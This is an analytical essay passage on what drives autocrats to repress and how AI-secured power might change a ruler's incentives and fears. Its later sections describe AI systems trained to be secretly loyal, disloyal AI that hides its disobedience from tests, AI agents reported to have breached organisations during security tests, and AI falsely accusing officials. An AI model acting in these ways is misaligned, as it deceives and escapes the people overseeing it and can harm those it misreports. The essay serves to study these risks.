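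Their positions differed. The force that attacked Conakry was several times larger than Denard's and held parts of the city for longer, and Guinea had many more exiles willing to fight. But Kérékou was probably the less secure of the two when he took office. Army officers had overthrown one government after another in Benin since 1963, whereas Touré had led a mass party since before independence. Someone who knew only these facts could hardly have predicted that Touré would kill so many more people.

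Sangoulé Lamizana of Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso, was milder still. The army put him in power in 1966 after a general strike. He freed the president he had replaced. In 1978 he allowed a presidential election and didn't win outright in the first round. A coup removed him in 1980. A later government tried him for embezzlement, and the court acquitted him.

Such cases show that an insecure position is not enough to make a ruler kill on a large scale, though it may still raise the probability. They also point to a bias in the usual list of tyrants, which leaves out mild rulers who fell after a few years. If brutality sometimes helps rulers stay in power, the long-serving ones will be more brutal than autocrats in general, even if the position itself changes nobody's behaviour.

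### Evidence about personality

Betty Glad's *Why Tyrants Go Too Far* (2002) tries to explain why rulers such as Hitler, Stalin and Saddam Hussein took risks and committed cruelties that did not help them. She thinks they had malignant narcissism, a combination of grandiosity, suspicion and a weak conscience. On her account, these traits help a man rise because he charms people and breaks rules that restrain his rivals. Once he has absolute power, nobody corrects his fantasies, and he overreaches. The theory fits its examples well, but Glad chose rulers who had already gone too far. Testing it would require comparing them with narcissists who ruled more cautiously and with tyrants who were not narcissists.

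Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros made a broader comparison in *The Peculiar Personality of Strongmen* (2020), using experts' ratings of more than 150 candidates in elections around the world. The autocrats among them scored lower than other candidates on agreeableness and emotional stability, and higher on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. However, the experts already knew how these people had governed. Someone who has watched a president jail journalists will probably rate him as disagreeable, so the ratings may partly measure the behaviour they are supposed to explain. The study also omits dictators who hold no contested elections.

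In *Reducing Long-term Risks from Malevolent Actors* (2020), David Althaus and Tobias Baumann add sadism to this list. They argue that people with such traits are more likely to seek and win power and have been behind some of the worst atrocities in history, citing mainly Hitler, Stalin and Mao. They recommend developing tests of malevolence that a clever subject cannot cheat. Their evidence about dictators comes mostly from biographies, which have the same weakness as expert ratings. Biographers know what became of their subjects and look for early signs of it.

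The best evidence that individual rulers matter comes from assassination attempts and doesn't depend on assessing their personalities. In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken (2009) collected attempts on national leaders since 1875. In 251 of them an attacker fired a weapon or set off a bomb, and 59 leaders died. Attempts are more common in troubled countries, but once an attack has begun, whether the leader dies depends largely on luck. A bomb in Munich in November 1939 missed Hitler because he had left the hall 13 minutes earlier. Countries where the attacker succeeded should therefore be similar, on average, to those where he failed, and later differences between them should come from the leader's death.

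Jones and Olken found that a country was 13 percentage points more likely to move to democracy after an autocrat's assassination than after a failed attempt. Killing a democratic leader made no such difference. Part of the gap may come from the failed attempts, because a surviving autocrat can use the attack to justify a crackdown, though they found this effect small. Comparing successful and failed attempts makes it hard to argue that a system simply replaces one autocrat with another who does the same things.

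It doesn't show that character was the reason. An assassination also breaks up the network of loyalties around a ruler, which could weaken the regime even if his successor had the same temperament. And Jones and Olken measured changes in institutions and war, not torture or killing. Kendall-Taylor and Frantz argue in *When Dictators Die* that natural deaths are less disruptive. The two findings are compatible, because an old ruler's allies usually have time to prepare, and even after an assassination most autocracies do not become democratic.

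### Why the two causes are hard to separate

Suppose that 2% of a country's ambitious politicians are exceptionally ruthless, and that a ruthless one is twice as likely as anyone else to win each of the five contests on the way to the top. The odds that the winner is ruthless double with each contest, from 2:98 to 64:98, so about 40% of rulers will be ruthless. A system in which people gain power through betrayal and violence will therefore tend to have cruel rulers, even if holding office has no effect on them.

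Harrison uses the same selection effect to defend the view that Stalin was rational. He argues that would-be dictators who lack the right instincts and tastes drop out or lose to rivals, so those who remain behave much as a careful calculator would, without having to calculate. If he is right, a dictator can be suspicious by nature, and the structure of politics can still explain why a suspicious person came to rule. Character and position then can't be fully separated as causes of a purge, because the contest for power favored a character that suited the position.

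Hereditary rulers provide a partial test of whether autocrats are cruel mainly because the struggle for power favors cruel people. If so, rulers who inherited power should be milder than those who fought for it. Bashar al-Assad and Kim Jong Un were not milder, but both also inherited their fathers' police and may have learned from their fathers' methods.

Rulers also shape their own positions. Stalin was dangerous to his colleagues in 1937 because nobody could restrain him, but he had spent fifteen years removing everyone who might have. Leopold designed the Congo's government himself. A ruler can also create the danger he faces, because murdering some colleagues frightens the rest and makes them more likely to plot. A study that compared only rulers in equally dangerous positions would therefore miss part of the effect of character, because some of those rulers would have created the danger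 themselves.

Power may also change the people who hold it. David Owen, a doctor who served as British foreign secretary, and the psychiatrist Jonathan Davidson proposed in 2009 that some leaders develop a "hubris syndrome" in office, growing more reckless and contemptuous of advice, and that it usually fades after they leave. They based this on biographies of American presidents and British prime ministers, who face far more criticism than dictators do. If autocrats change in the same way, holding power could itself make a ruler cruel by late in his reign, apart from any effect of ageing.

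Researchers could better separate the effects of character and position by measuring people before they gain power. *Why Leaders Fight* (2015), by Michael Horowitz, Allan Stam and Cali Ellis, uses facts about leaders' early lives, such as military service, and finds that former rebels were more likely to start international conflicts. But former rebels also tend to govern countries that have just had a rebellion, which could partly explain the result. The book is about war, and no comparable study has separated the effects of early character and later position on how autocrats treat their own people.

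### How much each contributes

Some features of a ruler's position have large effects. Abuse is far rarer under full multiparty competition, and it is very unlikely that all those countries happened to choose gentle leaders. Within autocracies the effects are smaller but still substantial. For example, a regime's founders were three times as likely to be purged as later members. But these features only change the probability of abuse, and rulers left most founders in place.

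The effect of insecurity is less certain than the effect of restraints. *State Capacity, Democracy, and the Violation of Personal Integrity Rights* (2009) argues that leaders who are more secure and have more bargaining power over their opponents are less likely to violate people's rights. Yet torture tends to increase with a ruler's time in office, Stalin killed more people once he had beaten his rivals, and Leopold was in no danger from the Congolese. Neither Leopold nor Stalin in 1937 had anyone nearby who could make him stop, whereas the leaders who spared Molotov and Khrushchev had colleagues who could restrain them.

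Character seems to matter most for the scale of the violence and the choice of victims. Touré and Kérékou both had reason to arrest people after a foreign raid, but the raids do not explain why so many more prisoners died in Guinea. A ruler's beliefs also determine whom he counts as an enemy, how much evidence he wants before he kills and whether he stops when the danger has passed. None of the studies can establish what share of the killing is due to the ruler's character. The share is probably larger where he has few colleagues, voters or foreign backers to satisfy, because he is freer to act as he likes.

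## Which incentives AI-secured power would remove

Stalin needed policemen to carry out his mass operations, and Leopold needed the Force Publique to collect his rubber. A ruler with AI-secured power would need far fewer people, because AI systems would do most of the surveillance, enforcement and production that now require human cooperation. No ruler is close to having such power. Governments use AI to watch people, and drones have become some of the deadliest weapons in Ukraine. But people still build, launch and repair the drones, and police officers still make the arrests.

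Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three ways someone could gain such power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey him alone. The head of an AI company could train systems to be secretly loyal to him and to pass that loyalty on to later systems, until the army buys one of them. Or a few people could keep the most capable systems to themselves and use them to plan a takeover, design weapons or hack into the army's robots. All this assumes AI that surpasses top human experts and robots that can fully replace soldiers, which Forethought considered far beyond the systems of April 2025. AI has since become much better at mental work, but robots still can't do most of a soldier's job.

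Robots would also have to become cheaper. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to run, which might fall below $1 with mass production. If a country needs Quinlivan's 20 security personnel per 1,000 people, and each works 1,800 hours a year, the same hours of robot work would cost about $650 a year per inhabitant at $18 an hour, which few poor autocracies could afford. Many could afford the less than $36 per inhabitant it would cost at under $1 an hour.

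### The case for a milder ruler

Few writers have asked directly how such a ruler would behave. Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, points out that people often treat others badly for instrumental reasons, and that someone who already ruled a world of great abundance would have fewer of those reasons. The ruler might therefore act more morally once his power was secure. A more hopeful contributor to *Alignment to Evil*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong, expects anyone whose empathy outweighs their sadism to grow more generous with unlimited power.

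Neither of them offers a model, but the theories of repression suggest an argument for the same conclusion:

1. AI enforcers replace soldiers and police who could mutiny or stand aside.
2. AI surveillance separates the ruler's enemies from everyone else.
3. AI production pays for whatever the ruler wants.
4. So the ruler has nothing to gain from terrorising anyone.

The conclusion covers only instrumental cruelty. It also assumes that the AI works and obeys the ruler, which may turn out to be false.

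### Enforcers who cannot mutiny

The first premise would remove the most incentives. If no officer commands any troops, a ruler has no reason to prefer incompetent agents, set rival agencies against each other or drive an ethnic group out of the army. In Sudduth's model, a ruler purges the elite because it would otherwise become more dangerous later, so he gains nothing from a purge once a coup has no chance of success. In selectorate theory, a ruler who needs no coalition hands out no private goods. Ordinary people then can't hope for such rewards from a challenger, so the ruler has less reason to frighten them.

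AI could also make succession less dangerous. In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue that advanced AI could preserve a set of goals for an extremely long time. An institution could store the goals digitally, use backup copies to correct errors, and have loyal AI systems pursue them. A ruler who trusted such a system would not need an heir to protect his legacy. Mao had reason to expect that Liu Shaoqi would denounce him after he died. With such a system, he would have had less cause to destroy Liu. But a cruel ruler could also use it to continue his policies long after his death.

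Rulers also repress people to please their own elites. In *Strong economies, strongman leaders*, Kaire (2026) argues that dictators who open their economies often crack down on the opposition to reassure party and army insiders, who fear that newcomers will take their place. Mexico's presidents did this to an opposition they had long tolerated. Abuses rose in about half of all autocracies after they liberalised. A ruler whose elites are weak doesn't need to reassure them this way. Kaire suggests that China's AI companies, whose success depends on Xi Jinping's favour, could give him an alternative base of support, though nobody knows to what extent they will.

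AI could therefore weaken an established elite long before it replaces any soldiers. This might not make a country less violent. Frantz and her colleagues' findings on concentrated power suggest that weakening the elite may remove a restraint on the ruler's violence as well as a motive for it.

The period before automation is complete could be especially dangerous. Suppose a coup has a 30% chance of success today and none once automation is complete, and a successful coup would give the elite 80% of the total to be divided. In Sudduth's model, a coup now is worth an expected 24% of the total to the elite and waiting is worth nothing, so the elite should attack immediately. A ruler who expects this has reason to automate in secret or arrest his generals first.

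### Surveillance before automated soldiers

The second premise matters less than it seems to. In the eliminations model, surveillance makes the police more accurate, and automated enforcers raise the revolution threshold, the share of enemies above which a revolt succeeds. The table shows the share of the population a ruler must remove if 10% of the people are his enemies.

| Enforcers | Police right 90% of the time | Police right 99% of the time |
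|---|---|---|
| Human soldiers (threshold 5%) | 11% | 5.8% |
| Some robots (threshold 8%) | 4.8% | 2.4% |
| Enough robots to defeat any revolt | 0% | 0% |

Better surveillance reduces the number of victims, but the ruler still removes some of his enemies until he has robots that could defeat all of them. A ruler who would rather hold an election than remove more than 10% of the population switches to repression once better policing brings the number he must remove below that limit. Partly automated enforcers have the same effect. Complete automation ends the removals, but it also ends his need for elections. On this model, people could be worse off under a partly automated autocracy than before automation began.

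Autocracies are now in this intermediate stage, with AI surveillance and human enforcers. Xu Xu's *To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021) studies an earlier step in the same direction by comparing Chinese counties that introduced digital surveillance at different times. After introducing it, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists, and provided fewer public goods.

According to Xu, a government that can't identify its most determined opponents has to keep everyone fairly content. Suppose 20 people in a town of 1,000 would lead a revolt. Keeping the whole town content costs 1 per person, or 1,000 in total. If surveillance identifies the 20, the government can jail them at a cost of 10 each, or 200 in total, and stop spending money on everyone else. The other 980 people lose their benefits, although they never threatened anyone.

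Martin Beraja, Andrew Kao, David Yang and Noam Yuchtman found in *AI-tocracy* (2023) that Chinese local governments bought more facial recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later unrest. Weather that usually brings protesters onto the streets had less effect in places that had bought more of the technology. The companies with these contracts also developed more new software, including for commercial customers, so repression helped to pay for better AI. But the study measures protests, so it can't show whether the police hurt fewer people or more.

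The evidence on violence is mixed. In *Repression Technology* (2020), Anita Gohdes analysed more than 60,000 killings by the Syrian government and found that they were more often targeted where people had good internet access, which let the government monitor them, and more indiscriminate where people had little. This fits the claim that better information spares bystanders. But in *The Digital Dictators* (2020), Kendall-Taylor, Frantz and Joseph Wright found that autocracies which increased digital repression also tended to increase torture and killing. Rulers may use both when they feel threatened, so the correlation does not prove that one causes the other, but it gives no sign that digital methods are replacing violence.

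Surveillance can also identify more people to punish. In 2019, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published a leaked bulletin about a police data platform in Xinjiang. In one week of June 2017, the platform listed 24,412 people in the south of the region as suspicious. The authorities sent 15,683 of them for "re-education" and placed 706 in criminal detention.

### An income that does not depend on people

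AI production would remove the motive for forced labour, one of the most common forms of cruelty. Leopold would have had no reason to force villagers to collect rubber, and Macías no reason to force his citizens onto cocoa plantations, if machines had done the work more cheaply. A ruler with automated farms would also not need to take grain from starving peasants.

But in Bueno de Mesquita and Smith's model, the same change would remove most of a ruler's reasons to help people. AI income would be an extreme case of free resources, so the ruler would not need healthy, educated taxpayers. With automated enforcers, he would not need to provide public goods to satisfy supporters or prevent a revolt. He would also have less reason to ban newspapers and meetings, since no revolt could succeed however well people organised. The model predicts that he would neglect the population because he would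 neither need nor fear it.

Esteban and colleagues' theory predicts mass killing where natural resources are valuable, labour is unproductive, and institutions make the government share its income. The first two conditions could hold under AI-secured power, but a ruler whom nobody can force to share gains little from killing people who would claim a part. People could still be in danger if they occupied land or used water and energy that he wanted for his machines, as the Aché were when ranchers wanted their forest.

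### Losing the restraints as well

The main objection to the optimistic argument is that depending on people restrains rulers as well as frightening them. Poland's government bargained with strikers in 1980 because it needed its shipyards, and North Korea raised farmers' rations after they hid grain. Forethought warns that AI workers could make strikes and civil disobedience ineffective, and that a coup leader could eventually replace even his closest allies. He could then do whatever he wanted, which Forethought fears could lead to atrocities.

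Forethought also calls people's reluctance to follow unethical or illegal orders a crucial check on power. One of its examples is the Saturday Night Massacre of 1973, when the US attorney general and his deputy both refused to fire the prosecutor investigating President Nixon. The next official in line fired him, but the refusals increased public anger at Nixon, who resigned the following year.

The possibility that enforcers will refuse orders has often failed to protect the people who most needed protection. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes a German police battalion that shot about 1,500 Jews in Józefów, a village in occupied Poland, in July 1942. The commander first offered to excuse men who did not feel up to the task, and only about a dozen of some 500 accepted at once. Soldiers seem more likely to refuse when they face crowds of their own countrymen and think the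 regime may fall, as in Romania in 1989. Automated enforcers might therefore make less difference to a despised minority than to the majority, which soldiers' refusals have more often protected.

AI systems could in principle refuse orders more reliably than those policemen did. Forethought recommends training military AI to reject illegal orders. It also suggests that autonomous weapons should not fire on a country's own citizens, and that nobody should command enough of these weapons to stage a coup. But it accepts that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to taking power.

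*The Intelligence Curse* (2025), by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, compares AI with oil. Governments that live on oil have little reason to invest in their people, and Drago and Laine fear that AI will put governments and companies everywhere in the same position. Norway has shared its oil wealth widely, but it was already a democracy when companies discovered large oilfields there in 1969. Oman was not a democracy, and Sultan Qaboos still spent heavily on roads, schools and clinics after he took power in 1970, but he was fighting a rebellion in the province of Dhofar and needed to win over its people. A ruler with AI-secured power would not face such pressure from voters or rebels.

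*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence without a coup or a tyrant. Economies and states serve people partly because they need workers, customers, taxpayers and soldiers. As AI takes over these roles, people lose leverage, and each loss makes the next more likely. For example, workers who lose their wages have less money to campaign for laws that would protect them.

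Investments or a basic income might not be a secure living. Future of Life Institute's *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, an interview with Kulveit's co-author David Duvenaud, discusses how property rights could also erode. A basic income would depend on the goodwill of whoever controlled the state.

In another interview, with Wilbin, Duvenaud compares people's future position to that of the English aristocracy, which owned the land and had the political connections but mostly missed out on the new wealth of the Industrial Revolution. He also mentions kings, who once had absolute power and ended as figureheads, which suggests that an AI-secured ruler might himself lose control gradually. Both comparisons are somewhat reassuring, because most English aristocrats and later kings kept their lives and homes when they lost power. However, they were protected by laws that people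 with power still chose to uphold.

Other critics doubt that a ruler could ever stop depending on the population. *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, an essay on LessWrong, suggests that robot soldiers may follow orders human soldiers would refuse, and that governments may be able to identify and destroy dissenters cheaply. One commenter objects that a government can draw little power from a modern economy unless people accept its rule. Another replies that a ruler doesn't need to be popular if robots can guard the mines that supply the material for more robots and goods. The response to this is that no number of robots could protect mines from a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or displace everyone.

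That exception matters more than the number of robots. A human army might refuse to kill or expel a whole population, and an economy that relied on human labour could not survive the loss. If a ruler had AI enforcers and AI production but could not control a rebellious province, he could make concessions or destroy it, and his choice would depend far more on what he was willing to do.

### What the ruler wants

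A ruler's position can push him towards cruelty or away from it, whatever his character. A mild Ottoman prince had to kill his brothers or risk civil war, while the Nazi government kept some prisoners alive because it needed their labour. With AI-secured power, the prince could have spared his brothers, and the Nazis would have had no economic reason to spare anyone. Autocrats' behaviour would probably vary more than it does now, because it would depend more on their character.

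Abundance would reduce the share of a ruler's income needed to keep everyone in comfort. If that share fell to a thousandth, he would need to care about other people only a little to pay it. A ruler who cared nothing for them would still have no reason to pay, and one who hated them could make them suffer at equally little expense.

Davidson expects that people willing to seize this power would be more likely than others to have "dark triad" traits (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy). Some might also be sadistic or vengeful. Selection for ruthlessness might be weaker than it is among politicians today, because someone who took power through AI would not have to survive violent contests, but that person would still have chosen to rule without anyone's consent.

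Unlimited power also seems unlikely to make a ruler more generous over time. The evidence on torture under long-serving rulers and Stalin's record in the 1930s both suggest the opposite, although none of these rulers was completely secure.

*Alignment to Evil* argues that an autocrat who controlled advanced AI could have everything he wanted while other people had most of what they wanted, but acknowledges that this holds only where those wishes don't conflict. A ruler who wants palaces or a long life could have them without hurting anyone. But Hitler wanted a Europe without Jews, and greater wealth would not have changed that aim.

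## Which fears AI-secured power would leave or create

The optimistic argument assumes that AI could remove every danger to a ruler. Pessimists reply that security is never complete, because AI makes mistakes and somebody has to run it. They add that a ruler who sees more of what people do will find more to fear.

*How authoritarian states are building an international market for digital surveillance* (Global Voices, 2026) describes two examples from Russia. A 15-year-old girl received 70 hours of compulsory labour for writing the name of the dead opposition leader Alexei Navalny on a bus stop, in an area that anti-extremism police were monitoring. A pensioner wrote "No to War" on buildings and received three years of restricted freedom after surveillance footage led police to him. Neither endangered Vladimir Putin, and in earlier decades the police would probably never have found them.

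Better surveillance can make a population look more hostile even when it isn't. Suppose people make 1,000 disloyal remarks a week. Police who hear 1% of them report 10, and police who hear half of them report 500. A ruler who forgets that the police now hear more will think that discontent has grown fiftyfold.

### Innocent people who look dangerous

A system that rates how dangerous people are needs a threshold above which the police act. Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026), in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*, call choosing this threshold the autocrat's calibration dilemma. A lower threshold catches more real opponents who could otherwise organise unnoticed, but it also catches more innocent people, whose treatment causes anger.

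The dilemma is severe because real opponents are rare. Suppose, as in their example, that one person in 10,000 is a threat and the system is right 99% of the time. If it scans a million people, it will flag 99 of the 100 threats and about 10,000 innocent people, so only about one in a hundred of those flagged is a threat. If each case takes an officer ten hours to check, checking them all would take 56 officers a full year.

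In the eliminations model, police with the same accuracy made far fewer mistakes, but only because a tenth of its population were enemies. In a real country, a tenth of the people may hate the ruler, and perhaps one in 10,000 would organise against him.

Anastasopoulos and Lian claim that better AI can't solve this problem: "No amount of processing power can change this arithmetic of rare events." This is mathematically wrong, because the result depends heavily on accuracy.

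| Accuracy | Threats flagged (of 100) | Innocent people flagged | Share of flagged people who are threats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99 | 9,999 | 1% |
| 99.9% | 100 | 1,000 | 9% |
| 99.99% | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 99.999% | 100 | 10 | 91% |

A ruler could also use two less accurate checks instead of one system that is 99.99% accurate. If AI then reads the messages of everyone the first scan flagged, and is again right 99% of the time, about 98 threats and 100 innocent people remain flagged. This works only if the second check relies on different evidence. Any system that relies on phone location will again flag someone whose phone was near a protest because he lives there.

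Their claim is more convincing when it is about what anyone can predict. Many people would join a revolt only if thousands of others had already joined, so even they don't know whether they ever will, and no record of their past behaviour contains the answer. People also change their habits once they learn what the police look for. But a ruler who can react within minutes has less need to predict, because he can wait until people start to organise.

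Anastasopoulos and Lian accept that AI works well when the police already know whom they want. An article published with the Human Rights Foundation describes a Reuters review of more than 2,000 Russian court cases. The review found that cameras and facial recognition had helped police arrest hundreds of people. At first the police used the technology to find people who had attended protests. After the invasion of Ukraine in 2022, they also used it to stop people on their way to protests.

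Their main evidence for the dilemma comes from China's zero-Covid policy. A health app gave everyone a green, yellow or red code, and a red code could confine people to their homes. The app made mistakes, and in 2022 officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank customers' codes red to stop them travelling to a protest. After nationwide demonstrations that November, the government suddenly lifted most of its restrictions, which Anastasopoulos and Lian call "threshold whiplash". But the app was supposed to detect infection, not dissent, and the Henan officials abused it deliberately. People were also protesting against the lockdowns themselves, which would have been unpopular even without the app's errors.

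Recorded protests in China have continued to rise despite heavy surveillance, according to *AI is neither the autocrat’s silver bullet nor democracy’s death sentence* (Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues, 2026), but the *AI-tocracy* study found that police purchases of AI reduced later unrest. Both findings can be true, because cameras may prevent some protests while unpaid wages and land seizures cause others.

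### Data from frightened people

Repression frightens people into changing what they write and say, so AI trained on their words has the same problem as Wintrobe's dictator. The political scientist Eddie Yang argues in *The Limits of AI for Authoritarian Control* that the more a government represses people, the less its AI can learn about them. He earlier called this the "Digital Dictator's Dilemma", in an abstract that the blog post *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* reproduces.

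Farrell (2023), in *Fully automated data driven authoritarianism ain't what it's cracked up to be*, describes how Yang tested this. Yang took 10 million posts from Weibo, a Chinese social network, and scored them with a model that a Chinese company used to detect politically sensitive content. AI censorship became less accurate as earlier repression increased, and the loss was largest during political crises, when people started writing things they had previously avoided. Training on more censored posts hardly helped, but adding uncensored posts by Chinese speakers on Twitter improved accuracy considerably.

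The last result weakens the argument against AI-secured power. A government can get around its own censorship by collecting what people write in freer countries, though an autocrat who ruled the whole world would lose that source. Yang also tested censorship of public posts, which are only one of a ruler's sources of information. People who guard their words online may be less careful in private, and they can't easily hide where they go or what they buy. A commenter on Farrell's post adds that the Chinese Communist Party has managed since 1949 with reports from local officials and informants, so it may not need especially good data.

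The ruler's officials can also corrupt the data. In *Spirals of Delusion* (2022), Farrell, Newman and Wallace warned that AI could make dictators' decisions worse. They argued that it can undermine autocracies "by reinforcing their own ideologies and fantasies" (quoted in MediaPost's *The Decline Of Western Civilization, Optimized*). Officials whose careers depend on statistics will manipulate them, and in an autocracy fewer people can point out the errors. Farrell later described these arguments as plausible rather than proven. RAND's *The Future of China's Internal Security Apparatus* (2026) concludes that local officials still have strong incentives to manipulate data. It is based on the Chinese security forces' journals and planning documents.

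An AI system can confirm its own mistakes. Suppose two districts each have 100 political offences a month, and the police find them in proportion to the number of officers they send. If 60 officers go to the first district and 40 to the second, they will record 60 offences in the first and 40 in the second. A system that assigns the next month's officers in proportion to these records will send 60 and 40 again, and every month the records will seem to show that the first district is more disloyal.

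Some rulers may choose badly informed AI on purpose, just as some prefer loyal subordinates to competent ones. Global Voices reports that new Russian AI models are supposed to reflect values such as patriotism and that developers are expected to train them on Russian material. If the president used such a model for advice, its answers might contradict him less often, but they might also be less likely to show that a war is going badly.

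### Police and soldiers who are still human

Even with perfect information, an autocrat would still need people to make arrests. Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, points out that autocrats still rely on coercion, and that the people who carry it out can shirk, defect or disobey.

Iran's government installed AI cameras to detect women who didn't cover their hair. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, many women kept breaking the rule, and in January 2026 millions of people joined protests in all 31 provinces. The government survived by having its forces fire live ammunition and using foreign militias, and the death toll may have exceeded 30,000. Surveillance did not replace violence there, and the use of foreigners may mean the government doubted its own forces.

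A ruler can also use AI to watch his enforcers and officials. The post *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* (2026) gives the example of China's Zero Trust system, which compared more than 150 government databases and flagged 8,700 officials for embezzlement and nepotism. Local governments began to abandon it in 2019 under pressure from the officials it monitored. Subordinates whom a ruler still needs can apparently resist surveillance better than ordinary people can.

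A ruler's fear that his enforcers will disobey would disappear if machines could do their work. *Law-Following AI*, a legal article, warns that "AI henchmen" without a built-in duty to obey the law may carry out unlawful orders more readily than human officials. Machines will probably replace desk workers first. The head of the Russian broadcaster RT has said that some of its presenters are not real people, and that the police will never search their homes. Until robots can make arrests, a ruler may know exactly who his enemies are and still have to worry about whether the police will arrest them.

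### The engineers and commanders

Once AI replaces the police, the ruler will depend on the people who build and maintain it. *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen* calls them "digital praetorians", after the guards who protected Roman emperors and sometimes deposed them. A ruler can't judge their technical work, so they could delay a warning or hide a threat without his noticing. When IT specialists began leaving Russia in 2022, Putin's government tried to keep them content by subsidising their mortgages and letting them defer military service.

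The logic of purge timing suggests that a ruler might turn on his engineers before their AI systems are finished. Suppose the engineers would have a 10% chance of seizing control this year, a 40% chance next year, when the systems are nearly finished, and no chance after that, because the AI will then maintain itself. Next year they would have their best chance and nothing to gain by waiting, so the ruler has a reason to weaken them this year. They would tolerate a few arrests now because they expect to be stronger soon, but he still needs their work and can't arrest many of them. He might instead divide the work so that no team understands the whole system. The engineers, in turn, have a reason to keep the system dependent on their repairs.

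A promise of comfortable retirement would not reassure the engineers, since they could no longer enforce it. The ruler might still be in danger after dismissing them. If each of 200 engineers has a 1% chance of having kept secret access to the system, the chance that at least one has kept it is 87%. A ruler who can't find out who has access might imprison them all. Better AI could help him search for hidden access, but he would have to trust whoever built that AI.

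Forethought thinks the greatest risk of secret loyalties comes from the leaders of AI projects, especially those who have replaced their employees with AI. A president who replaced his many generals with systems bought from one of these leaders might still have to fear betrayal, now by a single supplier. A ruler who had led the project himself would have much less to fear from engineers.

The people who give the AI its orders present a similar problem. Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, worries that a drone army might have too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*. He fears that a handful of people could use it without anyone else's cooperation. An autocrat would want as few commanders as possible, because each one could plot against him. But if only he could give orders, anyone who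 stole his access would control the whole army.

Most autocracies can't build the most advanced AI and will have to rent it. OpenAI and Oracle will run the giant data centre that the United Arab Emirates is building in Abu Dhabi. The henchmen post compares such companies to the foreign guards of Byzantine emperors, who were hired because these guards had no local allies. Foreign engineers may be less likely to join a palace coup, but their government can withdraw them. In June 2026 an American export order barred all foreign nationals from Anthropic's two most advanced models, and the company switched them off for everyone until the government lifted the order on 30 June.

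### AI that does not obey

The historian Yuval Noah Harari has argued both that AI will strengthen dictators and that it may control them. In a 2018 essay that Farrell criticises, he expected AI to turn a long-standing weakness of dictatorships, that they concentrate information in one place, into an advantage. In *Nexus* (2024) he warned that a dictator who relies on AI to tell him whom to trust could become its puppet. He compared such a dictator to the emperor Tiberius, who let Sejanus, the commander of his guard, control what he heard.

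Tiberius eventually had Sejanus executed, reportedly after his sister-in-law smuggled him a letter. A ruler whose every message passed through one AI system might never receive such a letter. The AI could do harm even if it did not seek power. If it wrongly reported that the defence minister was planning a coup, the ruler, with little time to investigate and no independent source to ask, might have the minister killed. When Stalin's police reported a plot in the army, they at least had rivals who could have contradicted them.

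AI agents have already exceeded their authority. In 2026 OpenAI reported that its agents had probably attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a security test, and Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations. METR, a group that evaluates AI, thought OpenAI's agents had mainly been trying to find out how the test was scored. These incidents show that some of the most experienced developers can't yet guarantee that their AI will obey, though they don't show that AI would overthrow a ruler. In GZERO Media's *Can the US beat China at AI?* (2026), the former White House adviser Ben Buchanan says that China may be dangerously overconfident about its ability to control AI.

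An AI's good behaviour would not prove that it was loyal, because a disloyal AI could hide its disobedience. Suppose a ruler thinks there is a 5% chance that his AI would betray him, and he has a test that would detect half of all disloyal systems. If his AI passes, the chance falls only to 2.6%. He could make several systems watch each other, as Saddam Hussein did with his security agencies, but systems with similar designs and training may have the same fault.

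A ruler can't frighten or bribe an AI, so fear of it gives him no direct reason to terrorise anyone. That fear may even lead him to keep human soldiers and officials as a safeguard, who could then refuse his orders. The people in most danger would be the engineers he blamed for the AI's behaviour and any officials the AI falsely accused.

### Foreign rivals and rulers who never die

Other states will have AI too. Amodei has urged democracies to use it to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside", including by sending their citizens information that the regimes can't block. An essay in Foreign Affairs warns that autonomous cyber-agents could stay dormant in important systems for long periods and then halt large parts of an economy. A country that had replaced its workers and soldiers with AI would be especially vulnerable to such an attack.

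This danger could revive the fear of a fifth column. If machines did the fighting, an invader would have less use for the help of a minority near the border, but might benefit greatly from the help of one technician in a data centre. Citizens who follow foreign broadcasts would also look suspicious, and the ruler would have detailed records identifying them.

If AI led to medicine that greatly extended the ruler's life, he might no longer need an heir, and his allies might not have to wonder who would succeed him. But they could no longer gain power by waiting for him to die. Even a young son, whom Tullock considered the safest heir, would have to overthrow his father or give up hope of ruling.

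A longer reign also gives unlikely events more time to happen. A ruler with a 1% risk of losing power each year has a 74% chance of lasting 30 years but only a 5% chance of lasting 300. A ruler who expected to reign for centuries would have more years to lose than any ruler before him, so he might take precautions against dangers that Stalin would have ignored.

### Which fears better technology would reduce

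Better technology reduces a fear most reliably when nobody else can use it against the ruler. More accurate AI misjudges fewer citizens, and more capable robots replace more policemen, but foreign rivals can improve their AI at the same pace.

| Source of fear | Effect of better technology | People most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction errors | Reduces it, except where people have not made up their minds | Innocent people who look suspicious |
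| Corrupted data | Reduces it only if the ruler wants accurate reports | Groups that earlier records describe as disloyal |
| Human enforcers | Removes it once robots can do their work | Officers, until robots replace them |
| Engineers and commanders | Leaves fewer of them, but gives each more power | Engineers and commanders |
| Disobedient AI | Reduces it only if reliability improves as fast as capability | Officials whom the AI falsely accuses |
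| Foreign rivals | Does not reliably reduce it, since rivals improve too | People with foreign ties |
| A very long reign | May increase it | Allies who can no longer wait |

The fears most likely to remain are of engineers, commanders and rivals abroad. They would give a ruler reason to purge a few hundred people, but much less reason to kill hundreds of thousands.

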